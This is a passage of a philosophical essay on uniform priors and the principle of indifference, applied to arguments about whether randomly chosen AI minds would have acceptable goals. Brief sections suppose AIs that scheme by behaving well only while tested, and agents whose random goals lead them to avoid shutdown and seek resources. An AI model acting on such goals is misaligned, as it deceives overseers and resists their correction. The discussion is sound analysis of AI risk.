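The physicist E. T. Jaynes replied in 1973 that we can often find the right measure from what a problem leaves unspecified. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or exact position, so a correct answer can't depend on them. If we toss long straws onto a floor without aiming and record those that cross a small circle, we should expect the same mix of chords after moving the circle a few centimetres. Of Bertrand's three methods, only the one that spreads chords evenly by their distance from the centre meets this requirement, so Jaynes's answer is 1/2. He and a colleague tried it with broom straws, and the chord lengths matched his prediction.

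This account is hard to fault for straws. It works because everyone agrees that moving the circle across the floor doesn't affect the probabilities, but that agreement already relies on knowledge about floors and about people who toss straws without aiming.

Other problems have symmetries that rule out a uniform prior. Norton uses a puzzle from the mathematician Richard von Mises about a glass that contains wine and water. The ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2. If we spread probability evenly over the water-to-wine ratio, the chance that there is at least as much wine as water is 1/3. If we spread it evenly over the wine-to-water ratio, the chance is 2/3. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns either description into the other, so there can be no reason to prefer one of them. Any prior that respects this symmetry must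 make the chance 1/2, so both uniform priors violate it.

With a little more ignorance the symmetries contradict each other. Suppose all we know about a quantity $x$ is that it lies between 0 and 1. We could equally well describe it by $1-x$, or by $(1-x)/(1+x)$, since both of these also run between 0 and 1. Applying either relabelling twice brings us back to $x$, so the old and new descriptions are on a perfectly equal footing, and ignorance should look the same in each. For $1-x$ this means that

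$$P(x < 1/2) = P(x > 1/2),$$

and for $(1-x)/(1+x)$ it means that

$$P(x < 1/2) = P(x > 1/3).$$

Together these leave no probability between 1/3 and 1/2. Repeating the argument with cut-offs other than 1/2 removes the probability from the rest of the interval as well. Norton proved that this happens for any two such relabellings when one always gives a larger value than the other. Jaynes conceded in 1973 that some problems are so underspecified that no prior can satisfy all their symmetries. Norton points out that Jaynes omits this concession from his final book and instead dismisses "complete initial ignorance" as too vague to yield a prior.

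To use Jaynes's method on minds, we would need relabellings that plainly leave the problem unchanged. One candidate is reversing every goal, just as swapping high and low rewards turned Legg and Hutter's best agent into their worst. That symmetry would make an AI that wants people to flourish exactly as likely as one that wants the opposite. But it wouldn't determine how likely either is compared with an AI that counts sand, and the argument about random minds depends on that comparison.

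### Huemer's rule about explanations

Michael Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, proposed that when two descriptions compete, we should give equal probabilities to the possibilities that explain the others. Suppose Sue takes between one and two hours to drive 100 miles. If all possible times are equally likely, there is a 1/2 chance that she took less than an hour and a half. If all possible speeds are equally likely, the chance is 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3 because, over a fixed distance, her speed causes her journey time.

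In another of Huemer's examples, people have just created a conscious brain and put it in one of the 4 million states known to brain science. Of these, 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasant and the rest are neutral. Giving equal probabilities to the three kinds of feeling (pain, pleasure, neither) makes the chance that the brain is in pain 1/3, while giving them to the physical states makes it 2.5%. Huemer thinks 2.5% is clearly the better answer, because the physical state determines the feeling.

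The brain example is persuasive, but the rule leaves a lot undecided. A runner would describe Sue's journey by her pace, in minutes per mile, instead of her speed. Pace explains journey time just as well as speed does, and a uniform prior over pace brings the answer back to 1/2. The rule also requires us to know what explains what. If Sue had promised to arrive at a certain time, her choice of journey time would explain her speed. In van Fraassen's factory, the side length explains the volume if a machine cuts blocks to a chosen length, but the volume explains the side length if a worker pours a chosen amount of metal into an adjustable mould.

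Huemer accepts that his rule doesn't solve every puzzle, and that we often don't know which level is the most basic. He suggests using the most basic level we know of and revising our probabilities if we discover a deeper one, as chemists might have done on learning that atoms have parts. For an AI, that would mean putting a uniform prior on weights rather than goals, an approach that comes up again in the dispute over scheming. But training explains the weights, and people's decisions explain the training, so anyone who keeps following Huemer's rule to deeper levels ends up reasoning about companies and datasets rather than the space of possible minds.

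### White's argument from evidential symmetry

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that critics were wrong to blame the principle of indifference for the contradictions it seems to produce. His own example was a square of unknown size, but Keynes's countries also illustrate the point. Suppose our evidence supports France as much as Ireland, and also supports France as much as the British Isles. It must then support Ireland as much as "Ireland or Great Britain", which is absurd unless we have ruled out Great Britain. The principle applies only when the evidence supports each possibility equally. We reached the absurdity without assigning any probabilities, so White concluded that at least one of our judgements of equal support was wrong.

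White's argument clears the principle of inconsistency but makes the principle much harder to use, because we can no longer infer equal support from being unable to think of a reason to favour either side. *Impermissive Bayesianism*, one of the replies, finds that White's defence fails. Critics have also objected that two claims can be impossible to compare without being equally supported. For example, most people have no reason to favour either the claim that the first superintelligence will enjoy music or the claim that some planet within fifty light years has purple rain. If the two claims were exactly equally supported, the slightest extra evidence for the music claim should make it the more likely one, but few people would feel compelled to say that it does.

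In arguments about AI, White would require us to judge that our evidence supports each possible mind to exactly the same degree. That judgement seems hard to justify, because we know that programmers design AI systems for particular purposes.

### Pettigrew's worst case

Richard Pettigrew once defended equal probabilities without appealing to symmetry. In his 2016 argument, we choose a prior as we would choose an action, with accuracy as the goal. Since we have no probabilities yet, we can't work out which prior will be most accurate on average, so we should pick the one whose worst case is least bad.

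Suppose there are $n$ possibilities and we give them probabilities $c_1, \dots, c_n$. A common way to score inaccuracy is to add up the squared distances from the truth. If possibility $i$ turns out to be true, the score is

$$(1-c_i)^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} c_j^2 = 1 - 2c_i + \sum_j c_j^2.$$

The Brier score, where lower is better, is $1 - 2p + S$, where $p$ is the probability given to the true possibility and $S$ is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. With equal probabilities over $n$ possibilities, the score is $1 - 1/n$ whichever one is true. Any other prior gives some possibility less than $1/n$, and the squares of its probabilities add up to more than $1/n$, so it scores worse than $1 - 1/n$ if that possibility is true. With three possibilities, the uniform prior always scores 2/3. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 score a better 3/8 if the most probable possibility is true,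 but 7/8 if it isn't.

The mathematics is right, so the argument depends on the decision to care only about the worst case. *Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017) focuses on this rule, which decision theorists call maximin. Pettigrew has since changed his mind and, in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2021), defends the view that people can rationally take more or less risk with their beliefs, as they can with money. Suppose we give some weight $\lambda$ to the best case and the rest to the worst. If $\lambda$ is at most $1/n$, the uniform prior is still the best choice. If $\lambda$ is larger, we should pick a favourite, give it probability $\lambda$ and divide the rest equally among the others. With three possibilities and $\lambda = 3/4$, the favourite gets 3/4 and the others get 1/8 each.

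The threshold of $1/n$ is tiny for Byrnes's set of one-megabyte files, which has $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ members before any test of intelligence. Somebody who gave the best case even a thousandth of the weight would have to drop the uniform prior over those files and give one of them a probability of 1/1,000. The rule doesn't determine which file, so it could contain a kind AI or one that counts sand. Still, justifying equal weights on a space that size requires an extreme form of caution.

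The argument also takes the list of possibilities for granted. Pettigrew describes his six-year-old godson following the 2020 American election, knowing only that Joe, Donald and Jo are running. The boy might give each of them a probability of 1/3. Or he might give 1/2 to Joe winning and 1/2 to Joe losing, then split the second half equally between Donald and Jo. Pettigrew used to think the boy should divide his confidence equally among the most specific possibilities he could distinguish, but now thinks either answer is reasonable.

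Jon Williamson's *Justifying the principle of indifference* (2018) gives a related argument that can be about practical losses instead of inaccuracy. Williamson found that the accuracy version conflicts with evidentialism, the view that our evidence alone should settle what we believe. The practical version may give someone a reason to *act* as if each possibility were equally likely, but it gives no reason to think that the possibilities occur equally often. Wayne Myrvold's *Learning is a Risky Business* (2017) objects that Pettigrew's uniform prior also prevents people from learning from experience. This is a serious objection, and it depends on what the equal weights mean.

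### Ignorance without a single probability

Norton draws the opposite lesson from the same paradoxes. He thinks the principle of indifference is close to a platitude, and that the mistake is to assume that ignorance must be represented by a probability distribution. In his view, someone who is completely ignorant believes every claim that could be true or false to the same degree, even when one claim contains another, as "Ireland or Great Britain" contains "Ireland". White found this conclusion absurd and inferred that a premise was false, but Norton accepts it as a correct description of complete ignorance.

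He supports it with a story about codes. We are waiting for a message, sent as a number that we will look up in a code book. In Book A the number 6 stands for "sea", and in Book B it stands for "not sea". If we have no idea what is coming, then learning that the sender has switched books shouldn't change how strongly we believe the decoded message when we receive a 6. So we should believe "sea" and "not sea" to the same degree. Giving each a probability of 1/2 would meet this requirement, but the same argument applies to "land and sea" and its negation, and to every other claim that the codes can express, and no probability distribution can give all of them 1/2.

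On this view, someone who is completely ignorant about AI can't conclude either that it will almost certainly have unacceptable goals or that it probably won't. Norton argues that equal probabilities are proper only when we know enough to identify the right partition, so anyone who uses them is claiming to know something. But he admits that his own proposal has a serious drawback. This state of ignorance is hard to change through Bayesian updating, which makes it a poor starting point for learning.

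A less drastic option is to describe ignorance with a set of priors, which philosophers call imprecise credences. For the share of acceptable minds, we keep every prior from one in $10^{30}$ to 1/2, update each on the evidence, and assert only what holds under all of them. This seems a natural response to Bertrand's chord, where we could report that the probability is between 1/4 and 1/2.

The trouble is that a wide enough set never learns. Suppose some evidence is $L$ times as probable if a hypothesis is true as it is if the hypothesis is false. A prior of $p$ then becomes

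$$p' = \frac{Lp}{Lp + 1 - p}.$$

As $p$ runs over all the values between 0 and 1, so does $p'$. A set containing every prior in that range therefore still covers the whole range after evidence with $L = 1{,}000$, and we are as undecided as we were at the start. If we had kept only the priors from 0.1 to 0.9, the same evidence would have left us with posteriors from 0.991 to 0.9999. So we can learn from evidence using a set of priors if the set has limits like these. But the limits need to be justified, and ignorance justifies them no better than it justifies a single prior.

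White's 2010 paper gives another objection to imprecise credences. A friend who knows whether some claim is true writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with the true one on the heads side. She paints over the markings so that we can't tell heads from tails, then tosses the coin. It lands with the claim facing up. We now know that the claim is true if and only if the coin landed heads, so we must be equally confident of both. Before the toss, our credence in heads was exactly 1/2 and our credence in the claim was spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. Either the toss has given us a precise credence in a claim we know nothing about, or our credence in heads is no longer exactly 1/2. Defenders of imprecise credences usually accept the second option. They say that seeing the claim face up does bear on how the coin landed, though we can't tell how strongly.

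John Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, argues against very wide ranges of credence from the intuition that we should become less confident in each outcome as we add more outcomes to the list. A range that already stretches from 0 to 1 can't reflect that loss of confidence. The intuition seems right when a new horse enters a race, but wrong when somebody merely splits an old outcome in two, for example by distinguishing whether a horse wins in sunshine or in rain. When we hear that there are a vast number of unacceptable minds, it is often unclear whether we have learned of new possibilities or of finer divisions of old ones.

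Norton rejects sets of priors as well, because every member of the set is still an ordinary probability distribution, and he thinks that ignorance doesn't behave like one. He kept up his opposition in *Why Not Bayes*, a chapter of a later book in which he argues that no rules of inductive inference apply everywhere. The imprecise view still seems the most useful of these positions for arguments about AI. It lets someone say that the prior probability of acceptable goals could be tiny or substantial, and that they don't know which, provided they are willing to defend a lower limit.

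### Whether almost any measure gives the same answer

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, brought Bertrand's chord into the debate about AI. It compares counting an AI's possible goals to drawing a flat map of the globe. The common Mercator projection makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. Describing a complicated mind only by its goals also projects it onto something simpler, which can shrink or enlarge the region we care about. The post concludes that "random" means nothing until we know how the sampling works, and is as sceptical of confident optimists as of confident pessimists.

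A commenter replied that this only moves the problem up a level, to the choice of measure. We don't know which way of measuring the space is right, the commenter argued, but almost all of them give a small share to minds that value human happiness unless we put in "a bunch of very specific information". The author answered that this was "a counting argument about counting arguments" and open to the same objections.

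The author is right. To count measures, we need a measure over them, and whichever one we choose brings back the assumption we were trying to avoid. Suppose there are eleven possible minds, one of them friendly, and each measure divides a total weight of 1 among them. If we treat all such measures as equally likely, the friendly mind's average share is 1/11, exactly what it would get if we weighted the minds equally from the start. It gets more than half the weight in only one of every $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ measures, which looks like strong support for the commenter but depends on how we weighted the measures. If we instead sort the measures by how much weight they give the friendly mind and treat every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, half the measures give it more than half the weight.

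The commenter's remark about specific information is a better argument than the count. The commenter suggested imagining a neural network with a quadrillion layers and considering every possible setting of its weights. Some fraction of these settings would produce a superintelligence, and a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly, unless we added a lot of ad hoc detail to the measure. The author thought this was a more reasonable starting point, but offered a parallel from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs. Most would produce blobs of brain tissue or something similar. Yet intelligent animals with legs are common because evolution doesn't sample DNA at random, which is the same reason Gyges gave about proteins.

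Neither of them has measured the fractions they describe, but the parallel shows what is wrong with the demand for specific information. Natural selection can be described in a few sentences, but it concentrates probability on a minute part of the space of DNA. The detail comes from the environment, so a theorist doesn't have to write it into the measure. Training might do the same for AI, since it draws on an enormous amount of human writing and on people's judgements of what the system does, but it might not. The author says we don't know how hard it is to set up a process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill us, and we can't find out from the space of possible weights.

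Part of the commenter's idea holds up. If several people measured the space in different ways, each with some independent justification, and acceptable goals came out rare every time, that would be some evidence that such goals are hard to hit. How much evidence depends on how independent the measures are. Putting equal weight on programs, on network weights or on written descriptions of goals leaves out training in each case, so if training makes the difference, all three measures will be wrong for the same reason. So far the question is hypothetical, because nobody has worked out the share of acceptable goals under even one of these measures.

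The two also disagreed about whether to put numbers on such ignorance at all. The author was drawn to Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that can't be expressed as a probability. The commenter offered a bet, to be settled safely in another reality, in which you get a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and pay one cent if it does. The commenter said that it would be absurd to refuse, and that anyone who accepts has revealed a probability. The author granted the point in part, but said they would be reluctant to bet at odds near 50:50 and more willing further away, which is roughly how a person with a limited set of priors would behave. Accepting the bet also reveals very little, because it makes sense as long as the chance of survival is above about one in 100 billion. Someone who got a survival chance of one in $10^{30}$ from a uniform prior, and had no other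 evidence, should refuse it.

The commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* doesn't hold such a view about real systems. The commenter put the odds that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one to $10^{9999}$, but raised the probability to about 20% for a system built on a model trained to predict human text, and to perhaps 50% after further training. The commenter described these numbers as the first that came to mind, and thought almost all the work lies in figuring out how the details of training change the prior. The author agreed that counting arguments give some evidence, but thought they should count for less the further they are from how people train these systems. The commenter compared counting arguments to noticing that a mole is growing and has a blurred edge, which is a good reason to see a doctor but doesn't prove cancer. But doctors worry about such moles because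 they have a long record to go on, as the casino inspector does with the die.

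## What a uniform prior asserts

One commenter on Cooper's post said it is disputed whether a uniform prior has zero information. Part of the dispute is over what "information" means. By the usual measure of uncertainty, a uniform prior on a fixed list contains as little information as any prior can. But it can still imply very confident predictions, and some uniform priors make it impossible to learn anything from experience.

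### Entropy and relative entropy

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. For $N$ possibilities with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A uniform prior over $N$ possibilities has entropy $H = \log_2 N$ bits, the highest of any prior over the same list. A fair die has 2.58 bits, and a uniform prior over Byrnes's one-megabyte files has 8,000,000. So for a fixed list of possibilities, the uniform prior is the least informative one in terms of entropy.

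Keynes's traveller example shows that which prior has the highest entropy depends on how the possibilities are listed. Giving France, Ireland and Great Britain a probability of 1/3 each produces the maximum entropy for the list of three countries, 1.58 bits. On the list "France or the British Isles", the same prior has only 0.92 bits, below the maximum of 1. Giving France 1/2 and the other two countries 1/4 each reaches the maximum on the shorter list but has only 1.5 bits on the longer one.

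On a continuous space there isn't even a list to fix, and we need a measure before we can say how uncertain a prior is. What we can do without one is compare two priors. The relative entropy from $p$ to $q$ is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \int p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, dx,$$

which is zero if the priors are the same and positive if they differ, whatever scale we use to describe $x$. Take van Fraassen's cube, with a side $s$ of up to 1 metre. If side length is uniform, its density is $p(s) = 1$. If volume is uniform, the side is shorter than $s$ with probability $s^3$, so its density is $q(s) = 3s^2$. Then

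$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \int_0^1 \ln\frac{1}{3s^2}\, ds = -\ln 3 - 2\int_0^1 \ln s \, ds = 2 - \ln 3 \approx 0.90.$$

That value is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and equals 1.30 bits. The relative entropy in the other direction is $\ln 3 - 2/3$, about 0.43 nats or 0.62 bits. Each prior is meant to express ignorance, but each is informative when measured against the other.

We can also use these numbers to calculate how quickly cubes from the factory would expose a wrong prior. An observation gives one bit of evidence for one hypothesis over another if it is twice as probable under the first. If the factory makes all side lengths equally often, each cube gives an average of 1.30 bits against the prior that is uniform in volume. Ten cubes give an average of 13 bits, a likelihood ratio of about 8,000.

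If we make the $k$-th power of the side uniform instead of the volume, the relative entropy is $k - 1 - \ln k$ nats. With 100 scales for scoring minds, $k$ is 100 and the relative entropy is 94 nats, or 136 bits. So if a mind's worst score were uniform, observing one mind would on average provide 136 bits of evidence against giving every combination of scores the same weight.

### Two uniform priors on a thousand outcomes

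Suppose we are about to watch an AI handle 1,000 requests. For each request, we will write "yes" if the AI does what the user wanted and "no" if it doesn't. We have no idea how it will do.

We might give equal weight to each of the $2^{1000}$ possible sequences of answers. The number of sequences with exactly $k$ yeses is

$$\binom{1000}{k},$$

which is largest at $k = 500$ and falls away steeply on both sides. This is the same distribution as for 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1000}/2$, or about 16, so a frequency of 45% or 55% is more than three standard deviations from the middle. The probability that the frequency of "yes" falls between those two values is about 99.8%. That is a remarkably precise forecast from someone who has no idea.

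We might instead give equal weight to every long-run frequency of "yes" from 0 to 1. For $n$ requests, we can model this by picking the frequency as a random number between 0 and 1, then picking another random number for each request and writing "yes" if it is smaller than the first. All $n+1$ numbers come from the same distribution, so the first is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Every total from 0 to $n$ therefore has probability $1/(n+1)$. For 1,000 requests there are 1,001 possible totals, and 99 of them are between 45% and 55% "yes", so the probability of a total in that range is about 10%.

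The two priors differ even more on the probability that all 1,000 answers are yes. That probability is 1 in 1,001 with equal weight on frequencies and about 1 in $10^{301}$ with equal weight on sequences.

Now suppose the first ten answers are all "yes". Of the $2^{1000}$ sequences, $2^{990}$ begin with ten yeses, and half of those have "yes" as the eleventh answer too. Equal weight on sequences therefore still gives a probability of 1/2 that the next answer is "yes", as it would after any other start. Weighting the sequences equally amounts to treating every answer as the toss of a coin that we *know* to be fair, and no run of heads should change our mind about such a coin.

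With equal weight on frequencies, ten yeses in a row have probability 1/11 and eleven have probability 1/12. The probability of an eleventh yes after the first ten is therefore

$$\frac{1/12}{1/11} = \frac{11}{12}.$$

For a mixed record, the probability $1/(n+1)$ of getting $k$ yeses in $n$ answers is shared equally among the $\binom{n}{k}$ orders in which they could come. Dividing the probability of one such order followed by a "yes" by the probability of the order itself gives

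$$\frac{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}{(n+2)\binom{n+1}{k+1}} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which he used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

### Carnap's two measures

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), found the same contrast while trying to define how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He distinguished state-descriptions, which specify the properties of each individual object, from structure-descriptions, which specify only how many objects have each combination of properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* works through the case of four objects and one property. If the objects are marbles that may or may not be blue, there are 16 state-descriptions and 5 structure-descriptions.

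| Blue marbles | State-descriptions | Probability of each, with equal weight on states | Probability of each, with equal weight on structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

Suppose the first three marbles are blue. With equal weight on states, the fourth is blue with probability 1/2. With equal weight on structures, four blue marbles have probability 1/5, and three blue marbles followed by one that isn't blue have probability 1/20. The fourth marble is then blue with probability 4/5, which agrees with Laplace's rule.

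Carnap considered a hundred observed objects that all have some property. If every state gets equal weight, the probability that the next object has the property is still 1/2, which he compared to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". He instead gave equal weight to every structure, which raises the probability to 101/102. He justified this choice by its consequences and didn't claim that ignorance required it. Only the consequences could justify it, he wrote, because structures differ conspicuously from one another and the principle of indifference therefore gives no reason to treat them alike.

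Carnap's version also corrects a flaw in Laplace's rule, which gives every property an initial probability of 1/2, however specific it is. Suppose each object has ten yes-or-no properties, which makes 1,024 kinds of object. On his measure, after $s$ objects of the same kind, the next is of that kind with probability $(s+1)/(s+1{,}024)$. After ten such objects, this probability is about 1%, whereas it would be 11/12 if objects had only one property. Even a uniform prior that allows learning can make it very slow if we divide the possibilities finely.

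Carnap later arranged such methods on a scale. For a single yes-or-no property, they give the next "yes" a probability of

$$\frac{k + \lambda/2}{n + \lambda},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means slower learning. Laplace's rule has $\lambda = 2$. As $\lambda$ grows without limit we get back to equal weight on states, which never moves from 1/2.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The computer scientist David Wolpert proved a similar result for machine learning, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and an unknown function $f$ assigns an output to each input. A learning algorithm sees the correct outputs for $m$ of the inputs and guesses the rest. We count its errors only on inputs it hasn't seen, since otherwise it could score well by memorising. If every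 $f$ is equally likely, then the distribution of this error, given the data, is the same for all learning algorithms (Wolpert, *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, 2021).

The theorem holds when the loss is the same for every wrong guess, and for a wider class of loss functions called homogeneous. It also assumes that the outputs in the data don't depend on the values of $f$ at inputs outside the data.

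Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a simple version of Wolpert's theorem by counting. With $n$ possible inputs, $k$ possible outputs and data on $m$ of the inputs, $k^{n-m}$ functions agree with the data. At any new input, $k^{n-m-1}$ of them give each possible output, so under a uniform prior every output has probability $1/k$ whatever the data were. Our 1,000 requests are the case where $n = 1{,}000$, $m = 10$ and $k = 2$. A sequence of answers is a function that assigns "yes" or "no" to each position, the first ten answers are the data, and the next answer is "yes" with probability 1/2. Carnap's objection to equal weight on states and Wolpert's theorem therefore rest on the same count.

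Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 ways of predicting. Each way of predicting is right all three times in one history, twice in three, once in three and never in one, because each pattern of hits and misses comes from exactly one history. We can rebuild that history day by day from the predictions and the pattern.

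The theorem applies even to methods that nobody would use. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines two scientists with the same set of candidate algorithms. One picks the algorithm that performs best on held-out data, and the other picks the one that performs worst. The two scientists do equally well when their results are averaged over all functions.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think we can see the uniform distribution here as an "explicit assumption that learning is impossible". Wolpert calls the distribution a tool for comparing algorithms and doesn't recommend it. He adds that we get the same result by averaging over all priors instead of all functions. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that an even average over priors is just a uniform prior one level up. The same thing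 happened with the eleven minds, where equal weight on all measures again gave equal weight to the minds.

Schurz is right, though his illustration is incomplete. He gives equal weight to every probability that a single event could have and gets an average of 1/2. But if one such probability governs a whole sequence of events, the same weighting treats all frequencies as equally likely, which allows learning. Learning disappears when we average over every distribution on the sequences, because each sequence then gets the same average weight.

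Giving all patterns equal weight works for some real systems. Wolpert points to statistical physics, where physicists treat every combination of up and down spins in a model magnet as equally likely, and he cites thousands of experiments that support the approach. Schurz objects that those experiments are evidence about how magnets behave, while a prior is about what to believe before any experience. Both points seem correct. The physicists' equal weights were a claim about magnets that experiments could have contradicted, and nobody has run comparable experiments on minds.

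### Which uniform priors permit induction

Roger White defended the principle of indifference in 2010 and argued in 2015 that far more sequences are friendly to induction than unfriendly. Schurz refuted him in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) by counting hits and misses. If all sequences have equal weight, no prediction method has a better expected score than any other. Someone who holds this prior over infinite sequences is certain in advance that "yes" will come up half the time in the long run and that no computer program could generate the sequence. More data can't correct the prior, because it already rules out every world in which intelligent prediction would do better than guessing.

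A uniform prior over frequencies does permit induction, so Schurz calls the demand for a uniform prior "seriously ambiguous". He thinks that neither prior is objectively more natural and that every prior is biased in some respect.

Even equal weight on frequencies picks up only one kind of regularity. Suppose the answers alternate yes, no, yes, no for all 1,000 requests. This prior treats that sequence like any other with 500 yeses and keeps giving a probability of about 1/2 that the next answer is yes. It also makes the alternating sequence about 25 times less probable than equal weight on sequences does. Solomonoff's prior would pick up the pattern, because a short program can print it.

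### Jeffreys and reference priors

Statisticians often need a prior when they have little to base one on. In 1946 Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives equivalent priors whichever scale they use. The rule makes the prior density proportional to $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$, where $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information, which measures how well the data can distinguish nearby values of an unknown quantity $\theta$. If we switch to another scale $\phi$, the information is multiplied by $(d\theta/d\phi)^2$, so its square root changes as a probability density should. If one statistician describes a cube by its side length and another by its volume, the rule therefore gives both the same probabilities for the cube's size.

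People who use Jeffreys's rule to choose a prior for a cube's size must first agree on how the data arise. If they measure the side with a ruler whose typical error is the same at every length, the rule gives a uniform prior over side length. If they measure the volume by submerging the cube in water, with a typical error that is the same at every volume, the rule gives a uniform prior over volume.

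For a fixed number of yes-or-no outcomes, the rule gives a density proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the probability of another "yes" is

$$\frac{k + 1/2}{n + 1},$$

which is 21/22 after ten yeses. On Carnap's scale this is $\lambda = 1$. If the statistician plans to continue until the tenth "yes" instead of stopping after a fixed number of outcomes, the rule gives a different prior. It is hard to see why ignorance about an AI's reliability should depend on when somebody intends to stop counting.

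José Bernardo introduced reference priors in 1979. A reference prior is the one we expect the data to change most, measured by the expected relative entropy from posterior to prior as the number of observations grows. In well-behaved problems with one unknown quantity, the reference prior is Jeffreys's prior. With several unknowns, it can depend on which of them we care about most.

Because these priors depend on the experiment and the question, many statisticians call them defaults or conventions and don't claim that they represent pure ignorance. A shared default makes results easier to compare, and with plenty of data the choice of prior hardly matters. After 600 yeses in 1,000 answers, the probability that the next answer is yes is 0.5998 under Laplace's rule and 0.5999 under Jeffreys's prior.

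### Equal weight on everything an AI might do

A table could list whether an AI would act acceptably or unacceptably in each of a million situations. If all $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible tables are equally likely, the AI will almost certainly act unacceptably in some situations, and probably in about half. This prior seems to support pessimism strongly, but it also makes an AI's past behavior useless for predicting what it will do next. An AI that has acted acceptably in 999,999 situations still has a 1/2 chance of acting unacceptably in the last one, and so does an AI that has acted unacceptably in all 999,999.

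Neither side of the debate accepts this. Pessimists treat an AI that deceives its testers as a warning about what it will do later, and optimists take some comfort from good behaviour. Some pessimists think good behaviour in training is weak evidence about later behaviour, but they think so because the AI might be scheming. A scheming AI has to pursue a goal consistently across situations, and hardly any of the tables describe an AI that does.

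Other AIs can't help either. Ebtekar and colleagues show that if we give equal weight to every series of learning problems, we can learn nothing about the next problem from those we have already solved. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature has a fixed response to each of 19 inputs, and only creatures that respond correctly to the day's input survive. If the first generation contains every possible set of responses in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

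The prior also undermines the premise that the AI is intelligent. We normally infer intelligence from tests, but nearly all the tables that pass a given set of tests give random responses to all other inputs. Under this prior, an AI that had solved a thousand hard problems would still have only a 50% chance of getting the next yes-or-no question right.

Anyone who wants to argue from a uniform prior therefore has to make it uniform over something other than complete behaviours. The threshold unit with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ shows how much this choice matters. Suppose it outputs 0 on three of its four possible input pairs, and we don't yet know its output when both inputs are 1. Under a uniform prior over all 16 functions, that last output is 0 with probability 1/2. Under a uniform prior over $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$, the two functions that fit the known outputs are "always 0", with prior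 probability 13/48, and "both inputs are 1", with 1/48, so the last output is 0 with probability 13/14. A uniform prior over programs can also allow learning. A commenter on *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* noted that, with a cap on program length, such a prior barely differs from Solomonoff's.

Optimists need to do more than reject a uniform prior over behaviours, though. Wolpert warns that merely saying the true distribution isn't uniform doesn't show which learning algorithm to use. A prior can allow learning and still favour AIs that behave well only while being tested, so optimists need a reason to expect good behaviour in tests to continue once an AI has more power.

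## What can be predicted about an agent with random goals

A uniform prior over complete behaviours predicts nothing about an AI's next response, because it makes every response independent of the others. A prior over goals might predict more, because an agent that competently pursues one goal will pursue it in every situation, so its actions are connected. If many goals lead to the same action, we might expect that action without knowing the agent's goal.

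In the 2012 paper that named the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for his view that agents with a wide range of final goals would find it useful to survive, keep their goals unchanged, become more intelligent, improve their technology and acquire resources. The argument about random minds depends on a claim like this, because a strange goal such as counting sand threatens people only if it gives an AI a reason to interfere with them.

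Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's worrying conclusion depends on an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and that the accounts philosophers have offered undermine that conclusion. The formal work largely avoids this problem by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The question is then which action would be best under a randomly chosen utility function.

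### Three outcomes and one early choice

Suppose an agent can either take outcome A now or wait and choose between B and C later. We don't know which outcomes it likes, so we draw its utilities from a distribution that treats the three outcomes alike and makes ties impossible. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The agent waits unless A is its favourite, so it keeps its options open with probability 2/3.

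This answer does not depend on the shape of the distribution. If A is shutdown, most agents seem to prefer to keep running, whatever their goals.

Now suppose that A comes in ten harmless variants, which differ only in the colour of a light on the agent's casing, and that an agent heading for A can choose the colour. There are now twelve outcomes. If each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the favourite is a variant of A with probability 10/12, so the agent gives up B and C five times out of six.

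This is the same problem as Keynes's traveller, with A in the place of the British Isles. If the agent doesn't care about the light and values all ten variants exactly alike, they amount to one outcome and the probability of waiting goes back to 2/3. But we can't assume this, because we were supposed to know nothing about the agent's goals. The probability depends on how many independent chances each action has of leading to something the agent values highly, and we can't determine that from a list of outcomes.

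### Turner and colleagues' permutations

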